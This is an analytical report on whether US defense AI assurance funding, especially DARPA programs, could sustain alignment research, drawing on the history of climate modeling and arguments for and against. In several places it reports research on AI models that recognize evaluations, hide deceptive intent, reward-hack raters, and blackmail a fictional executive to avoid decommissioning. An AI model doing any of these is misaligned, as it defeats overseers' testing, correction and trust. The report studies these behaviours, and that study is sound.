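# Defense AI assurance programs as hosts for alignment research

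## Military AI assurance and the climate-modeling precedent

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave as required in its intended use. Military and national-security agencies fund a good deal of AI assurance, and much of it resembles alignment research because it involves explaining what a model is doing, defending it against people who tamper with its inputs, and testing it before anyone relies on it. The best-known funder in the United States is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds time-limited research programs for the US military. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the aim as "AI that we can bet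 our lives on" in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a public interview at the Washington think tank CSIS.

Whether alignment researchers could build on defense AI assurance funding for decades depends on whether it provides shelter, meaning support from a host with other purposes that lets a field continue its own long-term work. A host is an agency that funds or employs researchers and so influences what they study. Climate modeling is an encouraging precedent. It grew out of a weather-forecasting project that the US Navy and Air Force helped fund from the 1940s because they wanted forecasts, and it went on to address questions that had little to do with short-term forecasting.

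### Where the two kinds of work meet and part

A self-driving army truck might use a camera and a vision model, a neural network that labels what the camera picks up, such as roads, people, vehicles and signs. Such models fail in odd ways. In the CSIS interview, Turek gave the standard example, in which a specially designed sticker on a stop sign causes the model to label the sign as a speed-limit sign. A similar sticker can cause a model to label a tank as a school bus.

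An assurance team starts from a written requirement, such as that a truck must halt at 999 of 1,000 stop signs, by day and in rain, whether or not the signs have stickers on them. The team then gathers evidence from road trials, simulations and deliberate attacks, and perhaps a mathematical proof about part of the software. An alignment researcher would want nearly all of that evidence too. Both would want adversarial robustness and interpretability. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, its training data or the system itself. Interpretability means explaining a model's behavior from its internal workings or from systematic tests of its outputs. For example, a model that recognizes stop signs by their shape will fail in different places from one that relies on the pole and the street corner behind it, and both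 groups could use the same experiment to tell the two models apart.

The questions differ over the goal the truck has learned. Suppose that in every training run it drove behind a lead vehicle, and that the trainers scored it on reaching the depot. It could have learned to get to the depot or to follow whatever is in front, and both goals fit that record equally well. With either goal, the truck will meet its requirement in any test where the lead vehicle takes the right road. The difference will show only when the lead vehicle turns off somewhere else. An assurance team could catch this only if someone had thought to write a requirement about it, and alignment researchers worry most about the learned goals for which nobody thought to write one.

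A test result supports confidence only if behavior in the test is a fair sample of behavior in use. The truck's network might pick up on the look of a proving ground, such as its fresh paint and empty verges, and drive better there without any intent. A more capable system might behave well only because it has worked out that it is being evaluated, and then another thousand passed tests would add very little confidence. Requirements also become harder to check as systems become more capable. A person can see whether the truck identified a stop sign correctly, but there may be no officer who can check a system's supply plan for a whole campaign.

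Defense AI assurance and alignment research overlap most where people can specify correct behavior in advance and see when a system fails. DARPA's account of trustworthy AI in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* mostly concerns such cases. It describes technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people and meets security and social needs ethically. It lists three lines of research: theory that bounds what a system can do, engineering of systems that work as intended outside the lab, and teaming of people with AI. The theory research could include work on learned goals and behavior under test, but the description doesn't require it.

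### How Pentagon research money moves

Congress appropriates the Pentagon's research money a year at a time, and the Pentagon sorts it by how close the work is to a fielded system, under codes that run from 6.1 to 6.8. Most research that resembles alignment work would fall under the first three codes. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, quotes the official definitions:

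- 6.1, basic research, is study aimed at understanding, "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind," though in fields related to long-term national security needs.
- 6.2, applied research, looks for the means to meet "a recognized and specific need."
- 6.3, advanced technology development, pays for components and prototypes and for trying them out in the field or in simulation. Its projects should aim to move on into the acquisition process, where the military buys its equipment.

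For the truck, a theory of when networks learn the wrong goal would be 6.1 work. A method for spotting doctored signs would be 6.2, and fitting the truck with that method and driving it around a test range would be 6.3. The codes describe how far the work is from a product. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) disputes that 6.1 research, the furthest from a product, can be separated from military ends.

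The three categories received $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, which was 13% of the Pentagon's spending on research, development and testing and 2.5% of its whole budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The largest share of the research, development and testing money, 37%, went to upgrading systems already in service or cleared for full production. Funding for early-stage research also varies from year to year. Basic research fell from $2.68 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.40 billion in 2026, and the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists a request for $2.14 billion in 2027, a fifth less than in 2025. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Applied research rose to $7.94 billion in 2026, about a tenth of it from a separate budget law passed in 2025, and the request for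 2027 is $6.09 billion. Congress may change both requests.

By contrast, DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request of $5.039 billion for 2027. Nearly all of its money goes to the three early categories, mostly the two more applied ones. In fiscal 2021, 15% was for basic research, 39% for applied research and 44% for advanced technology development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The agency runs no laboratories. About 100 program managers spend the budget through contracts, and in fiscal 2020 companies did 62% of the work by value and universities 18%.

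A program usually begins with one manager's idea. The manager wins over the head of a technical office and the agency's director, then writes a call for proposals, called a broad agency announcement. In the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a computer scientist who took the job described the call as a "meta-grant proposal", because it is a proposal that professors answer with their own. The manager chooses among bids from universities and companies, and peer review is optional. At the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that funds much university research, managers must use review panels and mostly follow the panels' rankings.

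The program manager sets milestones before work starts, and a project that misses them can lose its funding to another. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA typically funds an idea for three to five years, and program managers stay for about as long, so roughly a quarter of them leave every year. DARPA's *Program Managers* presents the short terms as a source of urgency. Critics say the agency may pay for the same work twice because it has so little institutional memory. DARPA also has a faster track for AI ideas, on which work starts within three months of an announcement and researchers have 18 months to show that a concept is feasible.

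A line of research can still outlast a single program, as Turek's time at DARPA shows. In 2015, program manager David Doermann began building a program to detect doctored images and video. It started in 2016, Turek inherited it in 2018, and it ended in 2020. That year, a successor program designed by Turek began studying where a piece of media came from and whether someone had made it to deceive. Turek handed that program to Wil Corvey in 2022, and as of March 2024 it was due to wind down within the year. The work had by then run for eight years under three managers, and the second half came about because Turek wanted to continue it.

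Turek told CSIS that DARPA sees its investments as ranging from getting new capabilities to soldiers as fast as possible to creating research communities that the military needs and that neither industry nor academia has built. Alignment researchers would have to hope for the community-building kind. Even there, Turek said, DARPA starts from a perceived gap in the military's technical capabilities, or in its understanding of them, and forms a program around particular problems, rather than simply funding a field as the National Science Foundation might.

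DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 under a campaign called AI Next. The figure covers AI for national security in general and comes with no breakdown. "Explanation and assurance" is one item on the agency's list of AI techniques under study, which ranges from symbolic reasoning to statistical machine learning. About 70% of DARPA's programs use some AI or machine learning. For the Pentagon as a whole, Widder and colleagues cite a 2024 request of $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing. These sums are large enough to matter to any research field, but finding out how much has gone to questions an alignment researcher would recognize requires looking at the programs one by one.

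### From weather forecasts to climate models

In 1946 John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician who was devising ways to simulate nuclear explosions, began to argue for computing the weather. Both are problems in nonlinear fluid dynamics, as a history from the American Institute of Physics points out, so the machines and methods built for one served the other. The Navy, the Air Force and the civilian Weather Bureau paid for a small group of theorists in Princeton under the meteorologist Jule Charney. The military services wanted forecasts, and von Neumann also raised the possibility of using weather as a weapon. *Before 1955*, part of the historian Paul Edwards's online history of climate models, gives the example of inducing a drought to ruin Soviet harvests.

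Charney's group ran its first forecast in 1950 on ENIAC, an Army computer. They divided North America into a grid of 270 points about 700 kilometers apart and stepped the equations forward three hours at a time. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. The forecast was good enough that the three sponsors set up a joint forecasting unit, which began issuing real-time forecasts in May 1955. NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* dates the unit to July 1954, while *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) dates it a year earlier.

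A weather forecast starts from today's weather and loses accuracy with every simulated day, whereas a climate model computes the average weather that results from fixed sunlight, geography and physics of air. Averages were of little use for planning a military operation, but climate modeling used the same equations and computers as forecasting. In 1955 Norman Phillips, also at Princeton, simulated a two-layer atmosphere on a machine with five kilobytes of memory and got a plausible jet stream. Von Neumann used the result to raise government money for a long-term project, which began that year under Joseph Smagorinsky at the Weather Bureau. By 1965 his colleague Syukuro Manabe's group had a nine-level model that solved the basic equations for a hemisphere. The laboratory settled at Princeton in 1968 and is still there, as Edwards records in *1955-65*.

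The climate-modeling precedent is narrower than its reputation suggests. The armed services helped pay for the tools and the first staff, but the longest-running American climate-modeling effort developed within a civilian agency that had shared the costs from the start.

### Four conditions for shelter

That history suggests the four conditions below for judging a host. They were developed for this report and do not come from the historians or the Pentagon.

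1. The host needs the same tools as the field it shelters.
2. Researchers can publish their results.
3. Researchers can pursue questions the host did not ask.
4. The support lasts.

An agency that needs the tools and meets none of the other conditions is a customer, which may be welcome but is not shelter.

Militaries fund scientific research when they need the same tools as the researchers. Sweden is the clearest example. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a meteorologist who had trained much of the American field, first proposed computer forecasting to the Swedish civilian weather institute, whose leaders thought such experimental work belonged in universities. He then proposed it to the air force's weather service. According to Yang, the head of the service readily agreed because the cost was small relative to the military budget and his own short-range forecasts had stopped improving. In September 1954,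 during maneuvers with 45,000 troops, the service used the computed winds to predict where simulated nuclear fallout would drift. The equivalent for alignment research would be an agency that cannot field a truck until someone can explain the truck's vision model.

Publication let the field grow beyond its sponsors. Charney and von Neumann published the 1950 result in *Tellus*, a journal Rossby had founded in Stockholm, and a group in Tokyo was soon publishing papers that compared and extended it. A team at Britain's Meteorological Office was building a climate model by the early 1960s, but the team is almost unknown today. *1955-65* suggests this is probably because its members wrote up most of the work as internal memos. Whatever the reason for the memos, they kept outsiders from building on the work as effectively as classification would have.

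Freedom to ask other questions is the hardest condition to judge, because historians disagree about how much of it the sheltered scientists had. Jouvenet (2022), in *L'océan sous surveillance*, describes the two classic positions. Paul Forman argued that military funding radically changed the physical sciences, drawing physicists away from the laws of nature toward technical feats and gadgets. Daniel Kevles held that physicists kept control of their intellectual program. Even so, Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* describes defense-related agencies as the principal patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957.

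Phillips's experiment fits Kevles's side, but the history of oceanography fits Forman's. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s through the 1970s, and that the Navy's priorities kept them from it. An older study by Chandra Mukerji described the same scientists as a reserve force that the military maintained and called up only when needed, which would have left them freer. Jouvenet finds Oreskes convincing but notes that her evidence comes from a handful of research centers. If Oreskes is right, the Navy helped start climate modeling in meteorology while holding back climate research in oceanography. One plausible reason is that meteorologists had a second funder, the Weather Bureau, which was ready to take over work the military services did not need, while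 oceanographers depended far more on the Navy.

Oreskes also concluded that oceanographers had "painted their projects white," playing down in retrospect how far naval needs had shaped their work. People had long assumed the reverse, that oceanographers "painted their projects blue" by presenting pure research as naval work to get funding. In *Science on a Mission*, a review of her book, Watkins and Ohnesorge infer that a dominant funder can distort both scientists' choices and their testimony about those choices. A researcher's assurance that the sponsor never interfered is therefore weak evidence. The work the sponsor funded or dropped, and the results that were published, are better evidence.

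Duration is the easiest condition to check. Phillips's model came nine years after von Neumann's first advocacy, and the nine-level atmosphere from Manabe's group came nineteen years after it. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, later ran its own climate program. But on DARPA's current schedule, a program begun in 1946 would have closed by 1951, having produced one slow forecast and no climate model.

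## The case for hosting alignment research in defense programs

The case for hosting alignment research in defense programs combines four claims:

1. Militaries cannot field systems that hide their objectives or fail in new conditions, so they need alignment solved.
2. Companies underfund work that brings no quick commercial return.
3. Government budgets are much larger than philanthropic ones.
4. The military will deploy AI whether or not alignment researchers take part, so refusing to take part leaves worse systems in use.

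Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the software company AE Studio, has argued for military-style investment in alignment since early 2025. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) called for "DARPA-style" programs to bet on ideas that other funders ignore. That December, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) made the first two claims in the Wall Street Journal, in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* Their company has a financial interest in the question, since it advertises alignment research to government buyers and DARPA pays it to run a small alignment project, AICRAFT.

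The most careful version of the first claim appears in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that supports AI safety work, helped pay for it. The other two claims come up mostly in talks and in online arguments among alignment researchers.

### Whether a military needs alignment solved

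Rosenblatt and Berg start from the premise that defense planners want systems that can operate alone for long periods. Such a system would need stable goals, reasoning that people can follow through a long chain of decisions, a shutdown procedure it cannot get around, and resistance to an enemy's manipulation. Rosenblatt and Berg write that researchers have "barely begun to develop" these properties.

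The CNAS paper explains why ordinary testing may not be enough for neural networks. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software kept it from intercepting a Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing and verification, which worked reasonably well because engineers could trace the rules in the code. A neural network has no such rules, because its behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned in training.

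A misaligned system, in the paper's sense, has learned an objective other than the intended one. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. A misaligned system, such as the army truck that had learned to follow its lead vehicle, can also pass its tests. Its errors tend to compound, since a logistics program with the wrong goal keeps working toward it and may resist correction, whereas a mediocre one wastes some supplies.

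Two older experiments show how a system acquires the wrong objective. In one, people watching through a camera rated a robot arm on how well it grasped objects, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. In the other, an agent trained on obstacle courses that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

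Models that recognize a test are a more direct problem for the Pentagon's testers. On some of Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals an intent to deceive. If a poorly designed purchasing rule penalizes models for such admissions, developers may train them to stop making the admissions without making them any less deceptive.

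The paper's most dramatic evidence is weaker. Leading models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being decommissioned, but the scenario was contrived, and the paper concedes that misbehavior has so far been worse in experiments than in deployment.

Combat might bring out such faults more often. War produces situations unlike those in training, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Developers have also trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. A model would have to do these things when authorized and at no other time, which is harder to teach than a flat rule. More speculatively, training data contains many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and a model working for a military might be more inclined to act them out. These effects are plausible, but nobody has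 measured them. According to the paper, there has been only limited research on whether a military setting changes how often models misbehave.

CNAS then argues that trust will replace capability as the main limit on adoption. Agencies now restrict their AI systems. A system that helps with intelligence analysis sees only some of the data, one that helps with planning cannot carry out the plan, and one that helps with cyber operations runs in an isolated environment under human oversight. Each would be more useful with fewer restrictions, but lifting them is safe only if officials have good reason to trust the system's objectives. The paper identifies two cases where a mistake might be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, and a model that helps build its successors could pass its faults on to them.

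Militaries already field systems whose alignment nobody has established, so this argument is better than the claim that they "cannot" field unaligned ones. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through software from the contractor Palantir. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy explicitly ranked the risk of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment." Paul Scharre, a CNAS executive who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a rival's machines make worse decisions but make them faster, a military may feel forced to match their speed.

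Militaries can use poorly understood AI systems in narrow roles, but they would need better-aligned ones to hand over more authority. That need does not show that they will pay for basic research, because an agency that wants a reliable system can also restrict its use, test it more, switch suppliers or put the burden on the contractor. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that takes the last approach. It would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

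Agencies can easily avoid basic research until cheaper options stop working. If a model recognizes when it is being tested, for example, someone has to find out what it has learned. But the agency would first have to accept that its existing evidence is inadequate, which is awkward for officials who have already approved systems based on that evidence.

CNAS's recommendations are mostly about making the government a better buyer of AI. CNAS calls for alignment specialists in government, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal center that tests advanced AI, to add alignment to its work. It recommends test environments that realistically copy military systems, and exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators and tries to get past the safeguards. It says agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one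 model's faults do not spread everywhere and one model can check another. Agencies should also support outside evaluators and keep experts with security clearances on standby for a crisis. CNAS also calls for cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

Only one of the paper's eight recommendations is mainly about funding foundational alignment research. It is a short paragraph, and it names the National Science Foundation alongside DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. The paper recommends that the government be "a sophisticated customer and an active shaper of the alignment landscape." Such a customer would be useful to alignment researchers, but the government could follow nearly all of the recommendations without hosting any of those researchers.

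### Work that companies leave undone

Rosenblatt and Berg write, "Private labs optimize for commercial performance, which means critical security challenges go unsolved." They compare alignment to cryptography and semiconductor security, which the government funded because market incentives did not match defense needs. CNAS makes a milder argument, acknowledging that AI developers have a commercial reason to work on alignment because untrustworthy products are less useful. But developers are competing for market share on visible measures of performance, and they find it hard to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to problems that may arise later.

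DARPA also says that the market leaves some research problems underfunded, and its view matters more than that of advocates because it is a possible host. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a research program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, describes a gap between commercial AI and military demands. The problems in that gap "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so remain "underfunded and under-explored." In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides for an academic conference, the program's manager wrote, "The market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026). An agency justifying a new program has an incentive to describe a gap, but DARPA has also publicly committed to trying to fill this one.

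The claim is harder to reconcile with Rosenblatt's earlier essay, in which he argued that alignment work often pays for itself. He listed ten studies in which alignment-related techniques also improved performance. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It began as an alignment technique, and the major labs adopted it because it made their products better. If most alignment work were like that, companies would fund it themselves and there would be little need for DARPA to do so.

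The two positions are compatible if companies pay for the alignment that customers notice. Customers will buy a model that follows instructions better, but they won't notice a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular phrase until someone uses that phrase. On this reading, the market underfunds work on hidden objectives, rare failures, and problems that will arise only with more capable systems.

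Companies do more alignment research than the underinvestment argument suggests. Much of the experimental evidence in *Off Target* comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the work on blackmail, hidden triggers and models that recognize tests. Companies could publish good papers and still spend far too little, but nobody in this debate has estimated the size of the shortfall.

A market failure is also an argument for public funding in general, which the National Science Foundation could provide. The case for defense agencies in particular holds only where the problem is specific to defense, such as building a model that must deceive an enemy but never its own commander. The case for military funding grows stronger as the problem becomes more specifically military, but it also becomes less certain that the results will apply to alignment elsewhere.

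DARPA also has many gaps in commercial AI to fill besides alignment. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said in May 2026 that the agency works on what commercial AI cannot or will not do. Zoldi's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* lists his examples: thousandfold gains in speed, large cuts in power use, mathematical verification of model behavior, and bringing companies and academics together on national security problems. Only the verification work is clearly close to alignment research. DARPA also may not intend to keep funding the alignment topics it does support, since one stated aim of AI Forge is to make the research attractive enough for frontier AI companies to invest in it themselves.

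### What a larger budget could buy

In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025) called for funding alignment research "at levels matching the Manhattan Project" and for much faster military adoption of AI. Others have proposed that the Pentagon do its own alignment research. They reason that companies resist demands for more safety work because every hour of computing they use for it is an hour they can't use to make their models more capable. Research that the Pentagon paid for would add to the total without asking companies to give anything up.

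DARPA's budget alone is large by the standards of philanthropy, but it has to cover everything the agency does. Zoldi's account of Winchell's speech mentions shelf-stable artificial blood, atomic clocks and a study of whether to capture an asteroid. The relevant figure is how much of the budget a program manager could win for alignment in competition with projects like these.

Whether defense funding would help depends on what alignment research lacks. AE Studio thinks promising ideas go untested because talent and funding concentrate on a few agendas, and it offers researchers engineering teams, research managers and computing power. Money can buy all of these, as well as access to the largest models, which universities mostly lack. In DARPA's announcement of AI Forge, Marge describes research that needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, and that neither companies nor universities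 can easily do alone.

Experienced people are harder to hire quickly. CNAS notes that the relevant technical talent is concentrated in the private sector. A new defense program would have to hire from private companies or wait for universities to train more people. According to the same paper, alignment science also offers few robust signals of whether existing efforts are sufficient. As a result, a program manager who has to set milestones in advance might well fund whatever work is easiest to score.

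Rosenblatt and Berg also propose that major Pentagon contracts with AI companies require some computing power to go to alignment research, which would avoid some of these problems. The Pentagon was negotiating contracts of this kind worth up to $200 million each. Rosenblatt and Berg don't suggest a share, but 5% of a $200 million contract would be $10 million. The work would go to people who already have the models and the expertise. But it would stay inside the companies, under contracts that the Pentagon could end, so it would do little to build an independent field.

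### Deployment with or without alignment researchers

Supporters of hosting alignment research in defense programs argue that the military will deploy AI regardless, in reply to researchers who would refuse military money on principle. If every alignment researcher refused, they argue, the Pentagon would keep building and buying AI, with whatever safety the remaining engineers could manage. On this view, the researchers who refused would avoid taking part in military work but sacrifice the outcome they wanted.

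GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department's top AI officer dismissed calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament."

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether holding out can stop deployment. The company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems and expected to move the rest that month. If a leading supplier could not stop deployment, a few dozen academics are unlikely to.

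The Pentagon can read published research no matter who paid for it, so a researcher who turns down DARPA and does the same work on a philanthropic grant doesn't make military systems any less safe. Refusal makes a difference only if, without defense funding, the work would not happen or would not reach the people who build military systems. AI Forge's supporters have the second possibility in mind. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a June 2026 forum post, calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military applications.

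That goal is hard to reconcile with another common defense of DARPA's alignment funding, that AICRAFT is 6.1 basic research, much like a National Science Foundation grant, and not weapons work. Research that far from any product will do little for the systems the military fields in the next few years, while research close enough to improve those systems is harder to describe as basic science. A researcher could reasonably accept either kind of project, but combining the two justifications doesn't make a stronger case.

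The claim that militaries will deploy AI regardless also conflicts with the claim that they need alignment solved first. If militaries cannot field unaligned systems, researchers who refuse to help are holding deployment back. The two claims are compatible if, as CNAS argues, militaries will use flawed systems in limited roles regardless and give more authority to systems they trust. In that case, successful alignment research would change how much AI the military deploys as well as how safely it does so. People who want capable, trustworthy military AI will count that as a benefit, but people who object to the uses themselves will count it as a harm, which the argument from inevitable deployment leaves out.

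## The case against defense money and military framing

Opponents of defense funding for alignment research make two largely unrelated objections. The first is moral. They argue that researchers who take military money contribute to war, whatever they meant to study. The second is about engineering standards, and its proponents defend the military's own rules. They argue that AI companies have brought loose terms like "safety" and "alignment" into defense, where this language is displacing strict limits on how often a system may fail.

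### Enlistment in war

AE Studio encountered the moral objection when it advertised AICRAFT, its small DARPA-funded alignment project, on an online AI safety forum in early 2026. One reader replied that militaries pose the worst risk of misuse because they want AI that is dangerous by design. The reader compared the announcement to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling, and argued that better alignment would only let a military run more dangerous systems closer to the limits of safety. The reader also considered current American actions in Iran and Venezuela illegal, and counted DARPA as part of them.

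This objection applies to the goal of alignment as well as to the funder. If the user is an army at war, a perfectly aligned system does what the army wants. The reader thought AI should instead have firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behavior.

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, which weakens the objection that a commitment to peace is only a wish because nobody can make a model good by writing "be good" into its training objective. The Pentagon takes such limits seriously enough to want them removed. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites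 a legal researcher's reading of Google's contract for classified work, under which Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful it wants to do. An alignment researcher who wanted models to have their own scruples about war would be working against the host's stated policy.

Supporters also answered that AICRAFT is 6.1 basic research, so anyone who objects to it would have to object to all basic research on alignment.

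That answer holds only if the basic-research label separates the work from military ends. Widder and colleagues looked for that separation in the Pentagon's own calls for proposals. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the federal grants database, of which 9,292 came from the Pentagon. Keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023, which they loaded into a search engine. They used a clustering program to group calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, to identify programs that the Pentagon reissues regularly. They also used a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, to divide the text into 40 themes. The researchers used these tools to find documents worth reading closely and did not try to measure how common any pattern was.

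Widder and colleagues found military purposes throughout the calls for basic research. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites, in bold type, "blue sky" research, but its objectives include new military capabilities and training students "for the defense workforce." The Army Research Office suggested that work on laser-based sensing at historically Black colleges could support artillery targeting. Another basic-research call sought work on an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and included a path to later applied funding. Widder and colleagues infer that even a basic-research proposal has a better chance if it shows military relevance. They argue that the basic-research label gives researchers "moral wiggle room" to think of their work as unconnected to killing.

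Universities draw similar lines. Carnegie Mellon, which got 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, has distinguished weapons research from other military research. It classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university itself had not mounted any weapons on it.

Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring argument they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise what a technique has achieved, name a shortcoming that matters in military conditions, and cite it as the reason to fund more work. In 2011, they faulted game theory for modeling "emotionless geniuses" instead of average people. In 2021, they said reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had mastered chess and Go but might not work on "problems of practical interest." DARPA treated trust similarly in a 2022 call, blaming the limits of machine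 learning for the lack of highly autonomous systems and describing trust as key to adopting them. On this reading, alignment is the next small problem, and solving it removes an obstacle to more automated weapons.

The pattern is weaker evidence of militarism than it looks, because people who write grant calls in any field tend to describe past work as promising but incomplete. Widder and colleagues did not check whether civilian agencies write the same way, although they could have, since the database they started from covered the whole federal government.

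Researchers also influenced the Pentagon. Techniques appeared in its calls soon after they became prominent in academic work. In 2017 and 2018 officials were still complaining of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and some calls ruled it out entirely. By 2024 the Vannevar Bush call promoted AI in its sections on neuroscience and materials science. Widder and colleagues criticize this influence in both directions as "mutual enlistment". The researchers' influence also suggests that alignment researchers might be able to change what the Pentagon asks for.

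Widder and colleagues acknowledge that they studied calls for proposals, not awards. A call describes what an agency hopes to fund, but not which proposals won or whether the winners changed their research. A professor might add a paragraph about artillery to a proposal on laser sensing, win the grant, and then ignore artillery. The older account of the Navy's oceanographers describes them as working this way, but Oreskes disputes it. Gururaja, one of the three critics, thanks the military in the acknowledgments for some funding, which was not for this study and evidently did not stop him from publishing the criticism.

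Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers in Montreal, presented *The implicated scientist* (2026) at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject," someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it, and say the term is not meant to assign guilt. They argue that even basic research on a military grant brings universities and the military closer together and makes it easier for knowledge and staff to pass between them. They advise researchers to refuse military money where they can and seek funding from civilian government grants or trustworthy philanthropies.

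They acknowledge that tenured professors can refuse more easily than students, and that refusing may get harder. Canada, for example, plans to increase defense-related research and development by 85%, with AI as a key sector. They advise researchers who cannot avoid military money to examine how their work serves military agendas and to consider "possible ways to sabotage them through collective direct action." No agency would knowingly host a research field whose members followed this advice.

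How much the 6.1 label matters depends on the objection. If the worry is that published results will help build weapons, the source of the grant makes little difference. But the label does not address the worry that grants draw students into defense careers and tie a young field to the military, since the Vannevar Bush call lists both among its aims.

### Risk thresholds and the word "safety"

Before engineers can call a system safe, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, divide that decision into two steps, setting a risk tolerance and setting a risk threshold. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society is willing to bear. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce a risk and below which people may accept it.

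Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, about the level of routine risk people already accept. Designers would aim for one in 100 million. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept.

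The US military has its own safety standard, MIL-STD-882. As Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, the standard requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimize the rest, and it defines how much remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers often express acceptable risk as a maximum failure rate. On one common four-level scale, the maximum for a safety function ranges from one failure in every ten times it is needed, at the lowest level, to one in 10,000 at the highest. An army truck that must stop at 999 of every 1,000 stop signs would fall on the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

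A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its threshold in a particular setting. The evidence can be expensive to gather. A team would need about 30,000 approaches without a miss to show by testing alone that the truck misses fewer than one sign in 10,000. A truck that missed exactly one in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing that test.

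Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism," which means keeping old terms but changing their meanings. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, developers set a robustness target based on a safety case. That reverses the order, because the target should come from an earlier decision about tolerable risk, and the safety case should show that the system meets it. AI companies have also proposed "affirmative cases" that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability.

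Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model's safeguards, with no particular use in mind. General benchmarks aren't tied to a particular use either. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles shows little about its fitness to select targets. They also reject the idea that an AI system only needs to outperform the average person, because its failures are different from a person's and harder to predict.

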